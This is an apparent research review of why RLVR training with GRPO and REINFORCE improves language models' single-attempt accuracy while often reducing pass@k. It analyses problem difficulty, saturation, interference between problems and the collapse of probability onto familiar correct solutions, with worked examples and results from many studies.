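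Pass@k fell when GRPO used common digits or an equal mixture. With rare digits, it rose at first and later fell as errors on the common digits increased. A network that started GRPO from random parameters showed no decline on any of the three mixtures, so the decline depended on the earlier training. Making the digit counts in that earlier training more unequal also delayed learning on the rare digits. The experiment is much simpler than mathematical reasoning, though. The network chooses one of ten labels in a single step, and a digit is hard only because it was rare in the earlier training.

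The proposed mechanism is that the trained network remains close to a linear approximation of its starting point. Write f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x with parameters θ, and θ₀ for the parameters before reinforcement learning. If the parameters move only a little, then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where ∇f is the gradient, which describes how the output responds to small changes in each parameter. An update on another input x′ moves the parameters along the gradient for x′, and so changes the output on x in proportion to

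K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

This quantity, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much learning on one input carries over to another. In this near-linear or "lazy" regime, the kernel stays almost fixed, so the starting model largely determines what further training can learn quickly. Learning is fast when inputs that need the same answer have similar gradients, since progress on one then helps the others. Otherwise, the model has to change its internal representations first, which takes many more steps. In the digit experiment, a more unequal first stage lowered this gradient similarity for the rare digits.

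To test the idea on language models, Nguyen and colleagues built the linear approximation of several public models and measured the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities and the real model's. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical. It was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four RLVR models, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained by supervised fine-tuning. The RLVR models' internal activations had also shifted less from those of their base models. The share of parameters that stayed the same separates the two groups less clearly, at 46% to 80% for the RLVR models and 3% and 70% for the supervised ones.

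These measurements show that RLVR changes a model less than large-scale supervised training does. They support the explanation of slow progress on hard problems, but they don't explain why success on some problems declines. Yang established a crossover for DeepScaleR-1.5B, one of the near-linear models, so a model can lose pass@k while remaining near-linear. For this loss to occur, updates on some problems must also lower the success rate on others. The kernel allows this effect, but the study did not measure it between easy and hard mathematics problems.

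### Where the gains from mixed training go

Another way to study difficulty is to train on easy and hard problems together and sort the results by difficulty afterwards. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, 2025) compared two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, before and after training on MATH. They drew 256 responses per problem and grouped the problems by how many of the base model's responses were correct.

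Gains were largest on problems in the middle of the difficulty range. The 1.5B model's success rate rose by 36.6 percentage points on training problems with 65 to 128 correct responses and by 24.7 points on those with 17 to 64. It rose by 0.6 points on problems with 1 to 4 correct responses and by 0.5 points on those with none. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) similarly reports that most of the progress came from problems that the untrained model could solve within 16 attempts and the trained model could solve in one.

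Kim and colleagues conclude that training improves the less difficult problems at the expense of the most difficult ones, but their evidence of harm is weak. Of the MATH-500 problems with 1 to 4 correct responses before training, 16.7% had none afterward, while 22.2% moved up to a higher group. Those percentages are consistent with a group of 18 problems, of which three were lost and four improved. Even an unchanged model would lose some of them in a new sample. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 256 has a 37% chance of no success in 256 attempts, and one with a rate of 4 in 256 has a 2% chance. The average chance across rates of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in 256 is 14%, close to the 16.7% observed. Pass@256 on the test set also barely changed, going from 97.2% to 97.0% for the 1.5B model and staying at 95.8% for the 3B model.

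A related experiment in the same paper used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning and gives a stronger sign that a model can lose rare successes. The researchers kept only the training problems that the 1.5B base model had solved at least once, and fine-tuned it on correct solutions to them from a stronger model, QwQ-32B. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 60% to 68%, but 7 of the 18 rarely solved test problems had no successes afterwards, when resampling alone would explain two or three. A public model fine-tuned on 800,000 responses from DeepSeek-R1 lost only 2 of the 18. The two fine-tuning datasets differ greatly in size as well as difficulty, but the result still suggests that training on problems a model can already solve at least occasionally can make it lose rare successes, even when another model wrote the solutions.

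### When very hard problems damage a model

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion to Nguyen and colleagues. It reports that easy and medium problems give the strongest and most stable improvements, and that very hard ones can damage the model. The study also used GRPO and problems from MATH, but it classified a problem as easy if all eight of the base model's attempts were correct and hard if none were.

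The scores below are pass@1, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. The medium column uses the definition given with these results, which counts a problem as medium if at least one of eight attempts is correct.

| Model | Base | Full set | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 30.9 | 37.6 | 33.6 | 38.1 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.1 | 46.7 | 43.0 | 47.6 | 35.4 |
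| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 21.3 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 19.7 |

Training on hard problems alone gave the worst result for every model and left two of the three below their starting point. The medium set's lead over the full set is too small to mean much. One of the five benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer on it adds 0.67 points to the average, which is more than the medium set's lead for the 1.5B model. The two training sets may also be very similar. If the definition above applies, the medium set is the full set without its hardest problems, although another passage in the paper excludes easy problems from the medium category as well.

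The clearest evidence of damage comes from runs that trained the 1.5B model on one problem at a time, with ten runs each for easy, medium and hard problems. All 20 runs on easy and medium problems raised accuracy on MATH-500 above the base model's 64.0%. Three of the ten hard problems never produced a reward. The model learned to solve the other seven almost every time, although it had started with a success rate of 2% or less on six of them. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose in four of those seven runs and fell in the other three, to as low as 48.0%. The best of these seven results, 71.4%, came from the seventh problem, on which the model had started with a success rate of 43%.

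Rewarding rare successes on hard problems can reinforce the wrong behaviour. In one run, the model answered a geometry question correctly by writing only the number 40, without any reasoning. GRPO reinforced this, and over 58 steps the average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46 while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. Other hard problems had faulty answer keys. In one, the correct answer is the total cost of pills taken over 14 days, $574, but the key lists the cost for a single day, $41, so only a wrong solution can earn the reward.

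Hard-only training also caused larger changes inside the model. The researchers looked for features linked to reasoning using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features. Hard-only training strengthened 35 features that the other kinds of training did not, compared with 5 for easy-only training and 4 for medium-only training. It also suppressed the most existing features. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' view that learning from hard problems requires larger changes to a model's representations, and that those changes can destroy existing abilities.

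The two studies' results are compatible because one measures pass@1 and the other pass@128, and the same training can raise the first while lowering the second. Their hard sets also differ. Nguyen and colleagues removed every problem that the trained model never solved, which would also remove most problems with a wrong answer key, while the other study kept the unsolved problems. Both studies found that hard-only training does little for average accuracy and eventually reduces it. The pass@1 study did not report pass@k at large k for its trained models, so its results cannot show whether medium problems preserve pass@k better than easy ones.

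Rewriting hard problems can also make them more useful for training. For each number in a hard problem, the researchers created a version that hid that number, gave the original answer, and asked the model to find the hidden number. Training the 1.5B model on these versions gave an average pass@1 of 36.9, compared with 31.9 for training on the original hard problems. The new versions kept the same mathematical relations, but the model was more likely to produce a correct attempt to learn from.

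### Losses within an easy training set

Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a fixed budget of rollouts among problems per batch, rollouts per problem, and updates, where the budget is the product of the three. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they built an easy set of 6,000 problems that the model solved 30% to 60% of the time, and a hard set of 5,000 that it solved at most once in 16 attempts.

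Some of the easy problems ended training with a success rate near zero, although the model had solved each of them in at least 30% of its attempts beforehand. A training set without hard problems can therefore still produce losses. With 8 rollouts per problem, the model improved greatly on some problems and failed on others. Progress was more even with 128 rollouts per problem and one sixteenth as many updates, which kept the total number of rollouts the same. Cheng and colleagues attribute the losses to interference between problems, and the benefit of more rollouts to updates that treat the problems more evenly.

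The researchers measured how the number of rollouts per problem affected pass@4 and worst@4, a stricter score that counts a problem only if all four attempts are correct. On the easy set, worst@4 peaked at a larger number of rollouts than pass@4 did. On the hard set, pass@4 needed more rollouts to peak, because a larger group is more likely to contain a rare success. For problems that the model had failed 128 times, more rollouts raised pass@4 but could lower worst@4.

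The size of the training set also mattered. With 6,000 easy problems, performance on held-out problems kept improving up to 512 rollouts per problem. With 500 problems, it improved only up to 256 rollouts and got worse at 512. On small sets of easy problems, Cheng and colleagues saw the reward on held-out problems fall while the training reward rose, a standard sign of overfitting. This may be relevant to the decline in pass@256 that Yue and colleagues observed on a fixed set of 2,000 problems, but the overfitting result concerns average accuracy, which was still rising when their pass@256 fell.

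The easy and hard runs in this study differ in more than problem difficulty, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. The easy runs used a KL penalty and a bonus for randomness, because without them the model's outputs quickly became too uniform. The hard runs used neither, since both made training unstable.

### Easier problems that unlock harder ones

Training on easier problems can also teach a model to solve harder ones. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped network to a named endpoint. When the network had ten branches of length ten, the model never found the path during training, so every reward was zero and GRPO had nothing to learn from. Three other methods also failed, including one that directly rewards at least one success among N attempts.

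The researchers then changed the training set so that half of its puzzles had five branches of length five. With the same algorithm and reward, the model learned to solve the large ten-by-ten puzzles. A model trained only on the five-by-five puzzles solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten puzzles, and a model trained on both kinds solved about 85%.

Adding even easier puzzles did not help. When the added puzzles had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then answer, which fails when there are ten. When they had five branches of length two, it learned to look up a single connection and never learned to turn back from a wrong branch. In both cases it mastered the added puzzles but still failed the large ones. A mixture of all four kinds worked, so there was no need to know in advance which puzzles would help.

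Training on easier problems clearly raised success on harder ones here, but the puzzles that helped were not ones the model could already nearly solve. It initially solved only about 20% of puzzles with three branches of length three, and the five-by-five puzzles were even harder for it. All the puzzles also follow one rule, so a method that works reliably on a medium-sized network can be extended to a large one. Competition mathematics has no such rule, and Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether their result carries over to it.

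## Why more training on a solved problem adds almost nothing to pass@k

A model that solves a problem in 3% of its attempts is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256. The problem is then saturated, meaning that further training on it can raise pass@1 a great deal but can barely raise pass@256. Saturation explains why training on easy problems adds so little to pass@k at large k, but not why pass@k falls, because training that merely added nothing would leave it unchanged.

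### The value of a higher success rate

For one problem with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Its derivative with respect to p is the marginal value of a higher success rate, meaning how fast pass@k rises as p rises:

marginal value = k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

Turning one failed attempt into a success changes the result only if the other k − 1 attempts all fail, which has probability (1 − p)^(k − 1). The factor k appears because any of the k attempts could be the one that changes.

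| Success rate p | pass@256 | Marginal value, k = 1 | Marginal value, k = 256 | Gain in pass@256 if p rises by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.226 | 1 | 198 | 0.715 |
| 0.01 | 0.924 | 1 | 19.7 | 0.071 |
| 0.125 | almost exactly 1 | 1 | 4.2 × 10^−13 | 1.4 × 10^−15 |

Raising the model's success rate on a problem by one percentage point raises pass@1 by one point, whether the problem is easy or hard. For pass@256, the effect depends on the current success rate. The slope of pass@256 with respect to the success rate is 256 for a problem the model never solves, and it falls to 1 at a success rate of about 0.0215. Above that rate, a further gain raises pass@256 by less than it raises pass@1. *RSPO* (2025), which proposes an algorithm for optimising pass@k directly, uses the same comparison to find where that algorithm makes larger updates than ordinary reinforcement learning. In its example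 with k = 10, a model with a success rate of 0.5 fails all ten attempts less than once in a thousand times, so raising the rate further is redundant.

Raising a problem's success rate from 0 to 1 raises its pass@k from 0 to 1 for any k. With k = 1, pass@k rises in proportion to the success rate. With k = 256, 92% of the gain comes before the success rate reaches 0.01, and 99.6% before it reaches 0.0215.

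Whether a problem is saturated therefore also depends on k. At a success rate of 0.125, the marginal value is 3.1 for k = 8 but practically zero for k = 256.

### What reinforcement learning optimises

Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* that the gradient of pass@k on a problem is the gradient of pass@1 on that problem multiplied by the marginal value. The marginal value is never negative, so a small update that raises pass@1 on a single problem cannot lower pass@k on that problem. The two objectives differ only in how much weight they give each problem.

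Several common algorithms come close to weighting all problems equally, as pass@1 does. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that, with right-or-wrong rewards, these algorithms maximise the average of some increasing function h(p) over the training problems, where p is the success rate on a problem. The slope of h is the weight given to an increase in p. For REINFORCE, the basic algorithm that GRPO descends from, h(p) = p, so the slope is 1 everywhere and the objective is exactly pass@1.

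GRPO's preference for hard problems mostly disappears in small groups. For very large groups, h(p) = 2 arcsin(√p), and its slope, 1/√(p(1 − p)), is 31.6 at a success rate of 0.001, 10.1 at 0.01 and 3.0 at 0.125. With 8 rollouts, the finite-group formula that Davis and Recht derive gives slopes of 2.64, 2.61 and 2.26 at the same rates, and 1.86 at 0.5. A lone success among eight rollouts gets the same advantage whether the success rate is 0.001 or 0.0001, because eight rollouts are too few to distinguish those rates. As the success rate falls from 0.125 to 0.001, the slope for GRPO with 8 rollouts increases by 17%, while the slope for pass@256 increases by a factor of almost 5 × 10^14.

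These slopes measure how much a gain in success rate raises the objective, not how easily training can produce that gain. A gain on a hard problem may raise GRPO's objective slightly more, but correct rollouts on hard problems are so rare that the update is usually small or absent.

Davis and Recht also note that a sufficiently flexible model would maximise all these objectives by solving every problem every time. The difference in weights matters when the model falls short of this and getting better at some problems makes it worse at others.

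### How much eight rollouts reveal

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that most RLVR updates go to problems already saturated for pass@256. With eight rollouts per problem, the smallest nonzero observed success rate is 1/8. If that is the true rate, pass@256 is within about 10^−15 of 1. They therefore treat every problem with at least one correct rollout as solved, and call further updates on it overtraining.

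When one rollout in eight is correct, the true success rate may still be far from 1/8. For example, a problem with a success rate of 0.01 produces at least one correct rollout on about 8% of visits, and its marginal value is 19.7. Chen and colleagues account for this uncertainty in a second calculation, which also sets the problem weights in their proposed training method. They start by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, update on the observed rollouts, and average the marginal value over the resulting distribution. For k = 256, the average is 8.73 after no correct rollouts, 0.27 after one, and less than 0.01 after two or more.

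The value of 0.27 is small, but it is about a quarter of the value under pass@1 and far larger than the 4 × 10^−13 in the first calculation. It can be much too low if the training set contains many hard problems. Suppose half the problems have a success rate of 0.01 and the other half have a success rate of 0.5. A problem with exactly one correct rollout then has about a 70% chance of being hard and an expected marginal value of about 14.

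The argument is much safer for easy problems. If a model's success rate on a problem is 0.01, the chance that it gets seven or more of eight rollouts right is less than one in ten trillion. So if the model does get seven right, its pass@256 on that problem is already close to 1 under any plausible mix of difficulties.

Eight failures are less informative, because a problem with a pass@256 of 0.99 still produces no correct rollout on 87% of visits. The group with no successes therefore contains many problems whose pass@256 is already close to 1. More rollouts would better separate these from the harder problems. At a success rate of 0.05, the chance of seeing no success is 66% with 8 rollouts, 44% with 16 and 19% with 32.

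### Twenty passes over the same problems

This happened in the 20-epoch run by Chen and colleagues described earlier, which used the MATH training set with 8 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. The share of training problems with 7 or 8 correct rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3% by the end, so pass@256 could not rise any further on nearly two thirds of the problems.

The later epochs also barely improved accuracy on new problems. Between epochs 5 and 20, the success rate on the training set rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while pass@1 on MATH-500 stayed near 72%. The average scores on OlympiadBench and Minerva were as follows.

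| Average of the two benchmarks | Base model | Epoch 5 | Epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 26.5% | 37.3% | 37.7% |
| pass@256 | 79.7% | 75.2% | 70.6% |

The last 15 epochs raised pass@1 by only 0.4 percentage points and lowered pass@256 by 4.6, so the researchers also tested early stopping. But pass@256 had already fallen by 4.5 points in the first five epochs, while pass@1 rose by almost 11. About half of the loss in pass@256 came while training was still producing large gains in accuracy, so training for too long cannot be the whole explanation.

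The timing also differs between studies. In the run by Yue and colleagues described earlier, most of the gain in pass@1 came before pass@256 changed noticeably. Each study reports a single run of this kind, with a different model and training set, so it is unclear how much of the early loss is typical.

### Problems gained and lost during the run

Pass@256 can fall even when a model improves on some problems. Chen and colleagues tracked 976 problems from OlympiadBench, Minerva and AIME 2025, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 256 attempts was correct. The base model solved 711 of them.

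At epoch 2, the trained model solved 70 of the 265 problems that the base model had not solved. By epoch 20, it solved only 38 of them and failed to solve 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved. Overall, it solved 114 fewer problems than the base model, a loss of 11.7% of the whole set.

Some of these changes must come from resampling alone. To estimate how often this happens, the researchers considered a problem with no correct attempts in one set and c in the other. If its success rate had not changed, each correct attempt would have been equally likely to fall in either set. The probability that all c would fall in the second set is then

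C(256, c) / C(512, c)

This is 50% for one correct attempt, 25% for two and 3% for five. Of the 38 problems gained at epoch 20, 17 had at least two correct attempts and only 3 had at least five. Of the 152 problems lost, 91 had at least two correct attempts from the base model and 32 had at least five.

The study found that four times as many problems went from solved to unsolved as from unsolved to solved. This imbalance is stronger evidence of a real loss than the result on any single problem. If no success rate had changed, the two totals would be about equal, because a problem would be just as likely to move in either direction.

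The evidence for new abilities is weaker. Over six checkpoints, the model solved 134 of the 265 initially unsolved problems at least once, but some of these solves could be luck, because each checkpoint had a fresh set of 256 attempts. A problem with a 10% chance of being solved in one set has a 47% chance of being solved in at least one of six. A better comparison would draw six new sets from the unchanged base model and count how many of the 265 problems it solved. Some of the gains are probably real, since the model solved 68 of the problems at two or more consecutive checkpoints and had many correct attempts on a few.

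The exact counts also depend on the evaluation. The benchmark scores in the study's main results imply that the base model solved about 766 of these problems, not 711, which suggests that the two analyses scored answers differently. Those scores also imply that what appears to be the same run had a net loss of about 90 problems, which is smaller than 114 but still substantial.

On 120 of the 152 lost problems, at most four of the base model's 256 attempts were correct, an observed success rate of 1.6% or less. In this range, a small drop in success rate can cause a large drop in pass@256 while barely changing pass@1.

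### Runs restricted by the number of correct rollouts

Chen and colleagues then tried to find which updates cause the decline. They trained separate models, each updated only on problems with a set number of correct rollouts out of 8 (0, 1, 4 or 8). They grouped problems by the current model's rollouts, so a problem could enter or leave a group as the model changed.

Updating only on problems with no correct rollouts raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Updating on problems with more correct rollouts tended to lower pass@256, and the declines were larger at higher success rates. The researchers expected this pattern if updates on saturated problems cause the loss, but the runs differed in more than problem difficulty.

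The rewards were +1 for a correct attempt and −1 for a wrong one. When all eight rollouts are wrong, the update can only push wrong attempts down. When all eight are correct, it can only push correct attempts up. The balance between the two kinds of update therefore changes together with the difficulty of the problem:

| Correct rollouts | Correct attempts in the update | Wrong attempts in the update | Update under plain GRPO |
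|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 8 | none |
| 1 of 8 | 1 | 7 | yes |
| 4 of 8 | 4 | 4 | yes |
| 8 of 8 | 8 | 0 | none |

The kind of update, meaning whether the model learns from correct or wrong attempts, might explain the result without any difference in difficulty. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) trained the same model on MATH problems of all difficulties. Learning only from wrong attempts kept pass@256 on the MATH test set at the base model's 96.9%, while learning only from correct attempts lowered it to 91.2%. To separate the two explanations, a study would have to hold the kind of update fixed, for example by training only on wrong attempts, with easy problems in one run and hard problems in another.

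The comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, described in the previous section, avoids this difficulty because they used GRPO, in which the positive and negative advantages in every group add up to zero, whether the problem is easy or hard. Their easy-only run still lowered pass@128 more than their hard-only run did, although the hard-only run also made smaller updates.

The restricted runs are also limited as evidence about GRPO, which would learn from the groups with 1 or 4 correct rollouts but not from the groups at either end of the comparison. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* confirms this on 190 MATH problems that a 1.5B model had solved in all or none of 512 attempts. The advantages vanished during training, and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

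However, pass@k can fall even without updates on fully solved groups, in which every rollout is correct. In the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, GRPO, which did not update on these groups, lowered pass@256 on MATH-500 from 96.2% to 93.0%. REINFORCE, which did, lowered it to 92.0%. GRPO still trains on easy problems whenever at least one rollout fails.

The restricted runs may also have differed in the total size of their updates, because the number of problems varies between groups and changes during training. The researchers ran each configuration only once. The results are consistent with training on saturated problems being harmful, but they cannot show how much of the harm comes from the problems' difficulty.

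### Why saturation does not explain the loss

The marginal value k(1 − p)^(k − 1) can be extremely small, but it is never negative. If training raises the success rate on a saturated problem and changes nothing else, pass@k stays the same or rises slightly. For pass@k to fall, the success rate must fall on at least one problem.

In the earlier example, the drop in pass@256 came entirely from problem B. Training raised the success rate on problem A, but A's pass@256 was already close to 1, so it had almost no room to rise and offset the drop.

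*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly interprets the decline after RLVR as a polarisation of success rates, in which success becomes closer to certain on some problems and less likely on others. This pattern produces a crossover, but describing it doesn't explain why improvement on the first group should reduce success on the second.

Pass@k can fall partly because all problems share the same model parameters. In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) considers an idealised case in which each problem has its own policy and training follows the exact gradient. In that case, no problem's success rate can fall, so pass@k cannot fall at any k. This result comes from a mathematical model, not an experiment on language models, and Liu notes that it can fail temporarily when training uses small groups of rollouts. A persistent drop in pass@k still requires some connection between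 problems.

The tracking data also support this. The 152 lost problems came from held-out benchmarks, so the model never trained on them. Their success rates could change only because training on other problems changed parameters that the model also uses for these.

The same connection can produce gains. An update that makes the model more reliable at algebra might also raise its success rate on a harder problem that needs the same algebra. Prakash and Buvanesh saw such a gain in their network puzzles, though it came from puzzles that were far from saturated. Chen and colleagues state that updates on a saturated problem cannot expand what the model can solve, but the marginal-value formula covers only the problem being trained, so a near-zero value there does not show that the update has no value elsewhere.

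When training on a solved problem hurts performance on others, RLVR may not correct the damage. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that a hard problem's rollouts can all fail for long stretches, giving no signal for recovery, while updates from easier problems keep changing the shared parameters.

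## How training concentrates probability on familiar solutions

When a problem has two correct solutions, RLVR gives both the same reward. Training still favours the one the model already uses more, because the model samples it more often and each sample reinforces it. Nothing in the objective counteracts this. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that the objective depends only on the total probability of correct solutions, so a model that always repeats one correct solution can score as well as a model that spreads its attempts over many.

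### Two correct solutions and a wrong one

The effect is easiest to see if each complete solution is a single choice. Give solution i a score z_i, called a logit, and let a softmax turn the scores into probabilities:

π_i = e^(z_i) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all solutions)

Suppose the model produces a common correct solution with probability 0.3, a rare correct one with probability 0.1, and a wrong one with probability 0.6. The success rate p is 0.4. REINFORCE samples a solution and changes each logit by η × reward × (1 − π_i) for the sampled solution and by −η × reward × π_i for the others, where η is the learning rate. Averaged over samples, the change is

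average change in z_i = η × π_i × (r_i − p)

where r_i is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. This gives

- common correct: 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = +0.18η
- rare correct: 0.1 × (1 − 0.4) = +0.06η
- wrong: 0.6 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.24η

The updates for the two correct solutions differ only in the factor π_i, so the more common one gains three times as much. The table shows the results of applying the average update repeatedly with η = 1.

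| Updates | Common correct | Rare correct | Wrong | Success rate | Common : rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.40 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.383 | 0.113 | 0.504 | 0.50 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 0.564 | 0.126 | 0.309 | 0.69 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.694 | 0.120 | 0.185 | 0.81 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 0.828 | 0.095 | 0.078 | 0.92 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.99 | 31 |

At first, both correct solutions gain probability and the wrong one loses it. After the third update, the rare solution's probability starts to fall, and by the ninth it is below its starting value. This happens even though the rare solution's logit never falls, because the other correct solution's logit rises faster and the wrong solution has less and less probability left to lose.

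Lochab and colleagues derive the same pattern for GRPO, where the expected change in the log of the ratio of two correct solutions' probabilities is proportional to the difference between those probabilities. The ratio therefore tends to shift further toward the more likely solution. This shift slows as the model masters the problem. In the table, the ratio nearly triples in the first 10 updates, then grows by a further factor of 3.5 over the next 90.

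Real training uses random samples instead of averages, so chance can give one correct output a lead over others that started equal. In a small simulation with three correct outputs that started equal, Lochab and colleagues found that GRPO settled on an arbitrary one. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, found the same effect in a toy classifier that could correctly label a Persian cat either "Cat" or "Persian". Over 500 training steps, it always settled on a single label. Larger groups delayed this but did not prevent it. With momentum, which carries past updates forward in the optimiser, it happened within 20 steps.

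### What happens to solutions that no rollout contains

In GRPO, the advantages of a group add up to zero. For the softmax model, this means that a solution missing from the group keeps exactly the same logit, and its probability changes only because all probabilities must still add up to one. Fan and colleagues write the updated probability as

new π_i = π_i × exp(η × N_i × A_i / G) / Z

where N_i is the number of times solution i appears among the G rollouts, A_i is its advantage, and Z makes the total equal one. (They have 1/β in place of η, with β the strength of a KL penalty.) For an unsampled solution N_i is zero, so its probability is simply divided by Z. All unsampled solutions, right or wrong, therefore rise or fall by the same percentage. Fan and colleagues present the formula as the optimum of a KL-regularised objective, and their proof of that drops a factor of 1/π. But the formula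 describes a single GRPO step on a softmax exactly, and the result for unsampled solutions holds either way.

Whether unsampled solutions gain or lose probability depends largely on how easy the problem is. Fan and colleagues show that whenever the sampled correct solutions are more probable than the sampled wrong ones, Z exceeds 1, so every unsampled solution loses probability. For example, an easy problem might have a common correct solution with probability 0.80, a rare correct one with probability 0.02 and a wrong one with probability 0.18. If a group contains the common solution seven times and the wrong one once, a step with η = 1 raises the success rate from 0.82 to 0.90 but lowers the rare solution's probability from 0.020 to 0.016.

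On a hard problem, a model might assign probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01 to two correct solutions and 0.60 and 0.35 to two wrong ones. If the sampled group contains the more likely correct solution once, the more likely wrong one five times and the other wrong one twice, the probability of the unsampled correct solution rises from 0.010 to about 0.012. GRPO therefore reduces the probability of unsampled correct solutions most on easy problems.

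If no rollout is correct, GRPO makes no update on that problem, and updates on other problems can make correct solutions to it even rarer. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a related effect when the task changed, where RLVR on one objective made the behaviours needed for a later one too rare to sample and reinforce.

Some methods give wrong attempts a reward of −1, so they can learn even from groups in which every attempt fails. Making one wrong answer less likely frees probability, but that probability may not go to the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.010 and two wrong answers, X and Y, have 0.60 and 0.39. One REINFORCE update with η = 1 and no baseline gives the following:

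| Wrong answer sampled | Correct | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.0102 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Y | 0.0077 | 0.83 | 0.16 |

Penalising X mostly raises the probability of Y. Penalising Y raises the probability of X so much that the correct answer loses almost a quarter of its probability, even though the update only penalised a mistake. With very small steps, the correct answer gains slightly on average because X is sampled more often, but a single noisy update can raise or lower its probability. In practice, the harmful updates do not seem to dominate. As described earlier, Chen and colleagues raised pass@256 on two difficult benchmarks by training only on groups without a correct rollout.

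GRPO has a milder form of the same problem. When it lowers the probability of a wrong answer in a group that also contains correct ones, the freed probability goes to the unsampled solutions in proportion to their current probabilities, so a common wrong answer gains much more than a rare correct one.

### Proofs of collapse and measurements in small models

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, prove that the drift in the worked example puts all the probability on one good choice in the limit. They analyze a softmax policy over several equally good choices and one bad one. The result holds with probability 1 for both REINFORCE and GRPO, provided there is no KL penalty and the learning rate is small enough. The proof does not show how quickly a language model would approach this limit.

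If REINFORCE is trained with a KL penalty towards the initial policy and converges, the good choices instead keep their initial proportions relative to one another. The penalty can therefore preserve diversity among correct solutions but cannot increase it. Dang and colleagues prove this for REINFORCE but not for GRPO.

The paper's main diversity measurements come from supervised fine-tuning, which often precedes reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, for ten passes over 30,000 rephrased problems based on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They then sampled 100 solutions per test problem and measured the shares of distinct final answers and distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, and how similar the solutions were in meaning. Diversity fell on all three measures as training continued, and the model moved towards a single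 line of reasoning for each problem. Pass@1 kept improving, while pass@k at larger k peaked early and then declined.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning can narrow a model, but not evidence about on-policy sampling, because the training solutions were fixed in advance. The reinforcement learning experiments started from several fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained each with PPO, an older relative of GRPO. Pass@1 rose, and pass@k at larger k fell in some of these runs.

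Dang and colleagues connect the two measures with an inequality for k of at least 2:

average pass@k ≤ 1 − [(average failure rate)² + variance of p]^(k/2)

At the same average accuracy, a larger spread of success rates across problems lowers this upper bound on pass@k. On GSM8K, longer fine-tuning pushed success rates towards 0 or 1, as happens when a model settles into one answer per problem and is right on some problems and wrong on others. The bound is exact only at k = 2, so at large k a decrease in the bound suggests a lower pass@k but doesn't prove it.

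The paper's remedy is to average the parameters of an early and a late fine-tuned version of the model. The averaged model recovered almost all of the lost pass@k and also had a higher pass@1. Further training with GRPO reached higher accuracy with less data when it started from the averaged model than when it started from either version alone. Raising the sampling temperature also made answers more varied, but it lowered average accuracy.

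### Falling entropy

Most work on this kind of narrowing tracks entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads probability over its possible next tokens. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* reports that entropy drops sharply early in RLVR runs that do nothing to maintain it, and that accuracy stops improving as entropy runs out. The paper fits the relation

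R = −a × e^H + b

where R is performance on test problems, H is entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the run. At zero entropy, performance reaches its predicted ceiling of b − a. Fan and colleagues measured an entropy of about 0.08 late in a run with the DAPO algorithm, which left the model almost deterministic.

The same paper traces the change in entropy to the covariance between a token's probability and the change in its logit. If training raises the logits of tokens that are already likely, entropy falls. Easy problems are again the most likely main cause, because on them the likely tokens usually lead to correct answers. When the likely answer is wrong, the effect can reverse. In the worked example, entropy first rises from 0.90 to 0.98 while the wrong answer loses its lead, then falls to 0.17 after 100 updates. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) makes the same prediction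 but finds that real runs did not follow it reliably, because clipping also affected entropy.

Rewarding correct attempts seems to contribute more to the decline than penalising wrong ones. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes most of the drop in entropy to tokens with positive advantages. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) finds that correct samples sharpen existing patterns while wrong ones encourage exploration. Both findings fit the result described earlier from Zhu and colleagues, where training only on correct attempts lowered pass@256 and training only on wrong ones did not.

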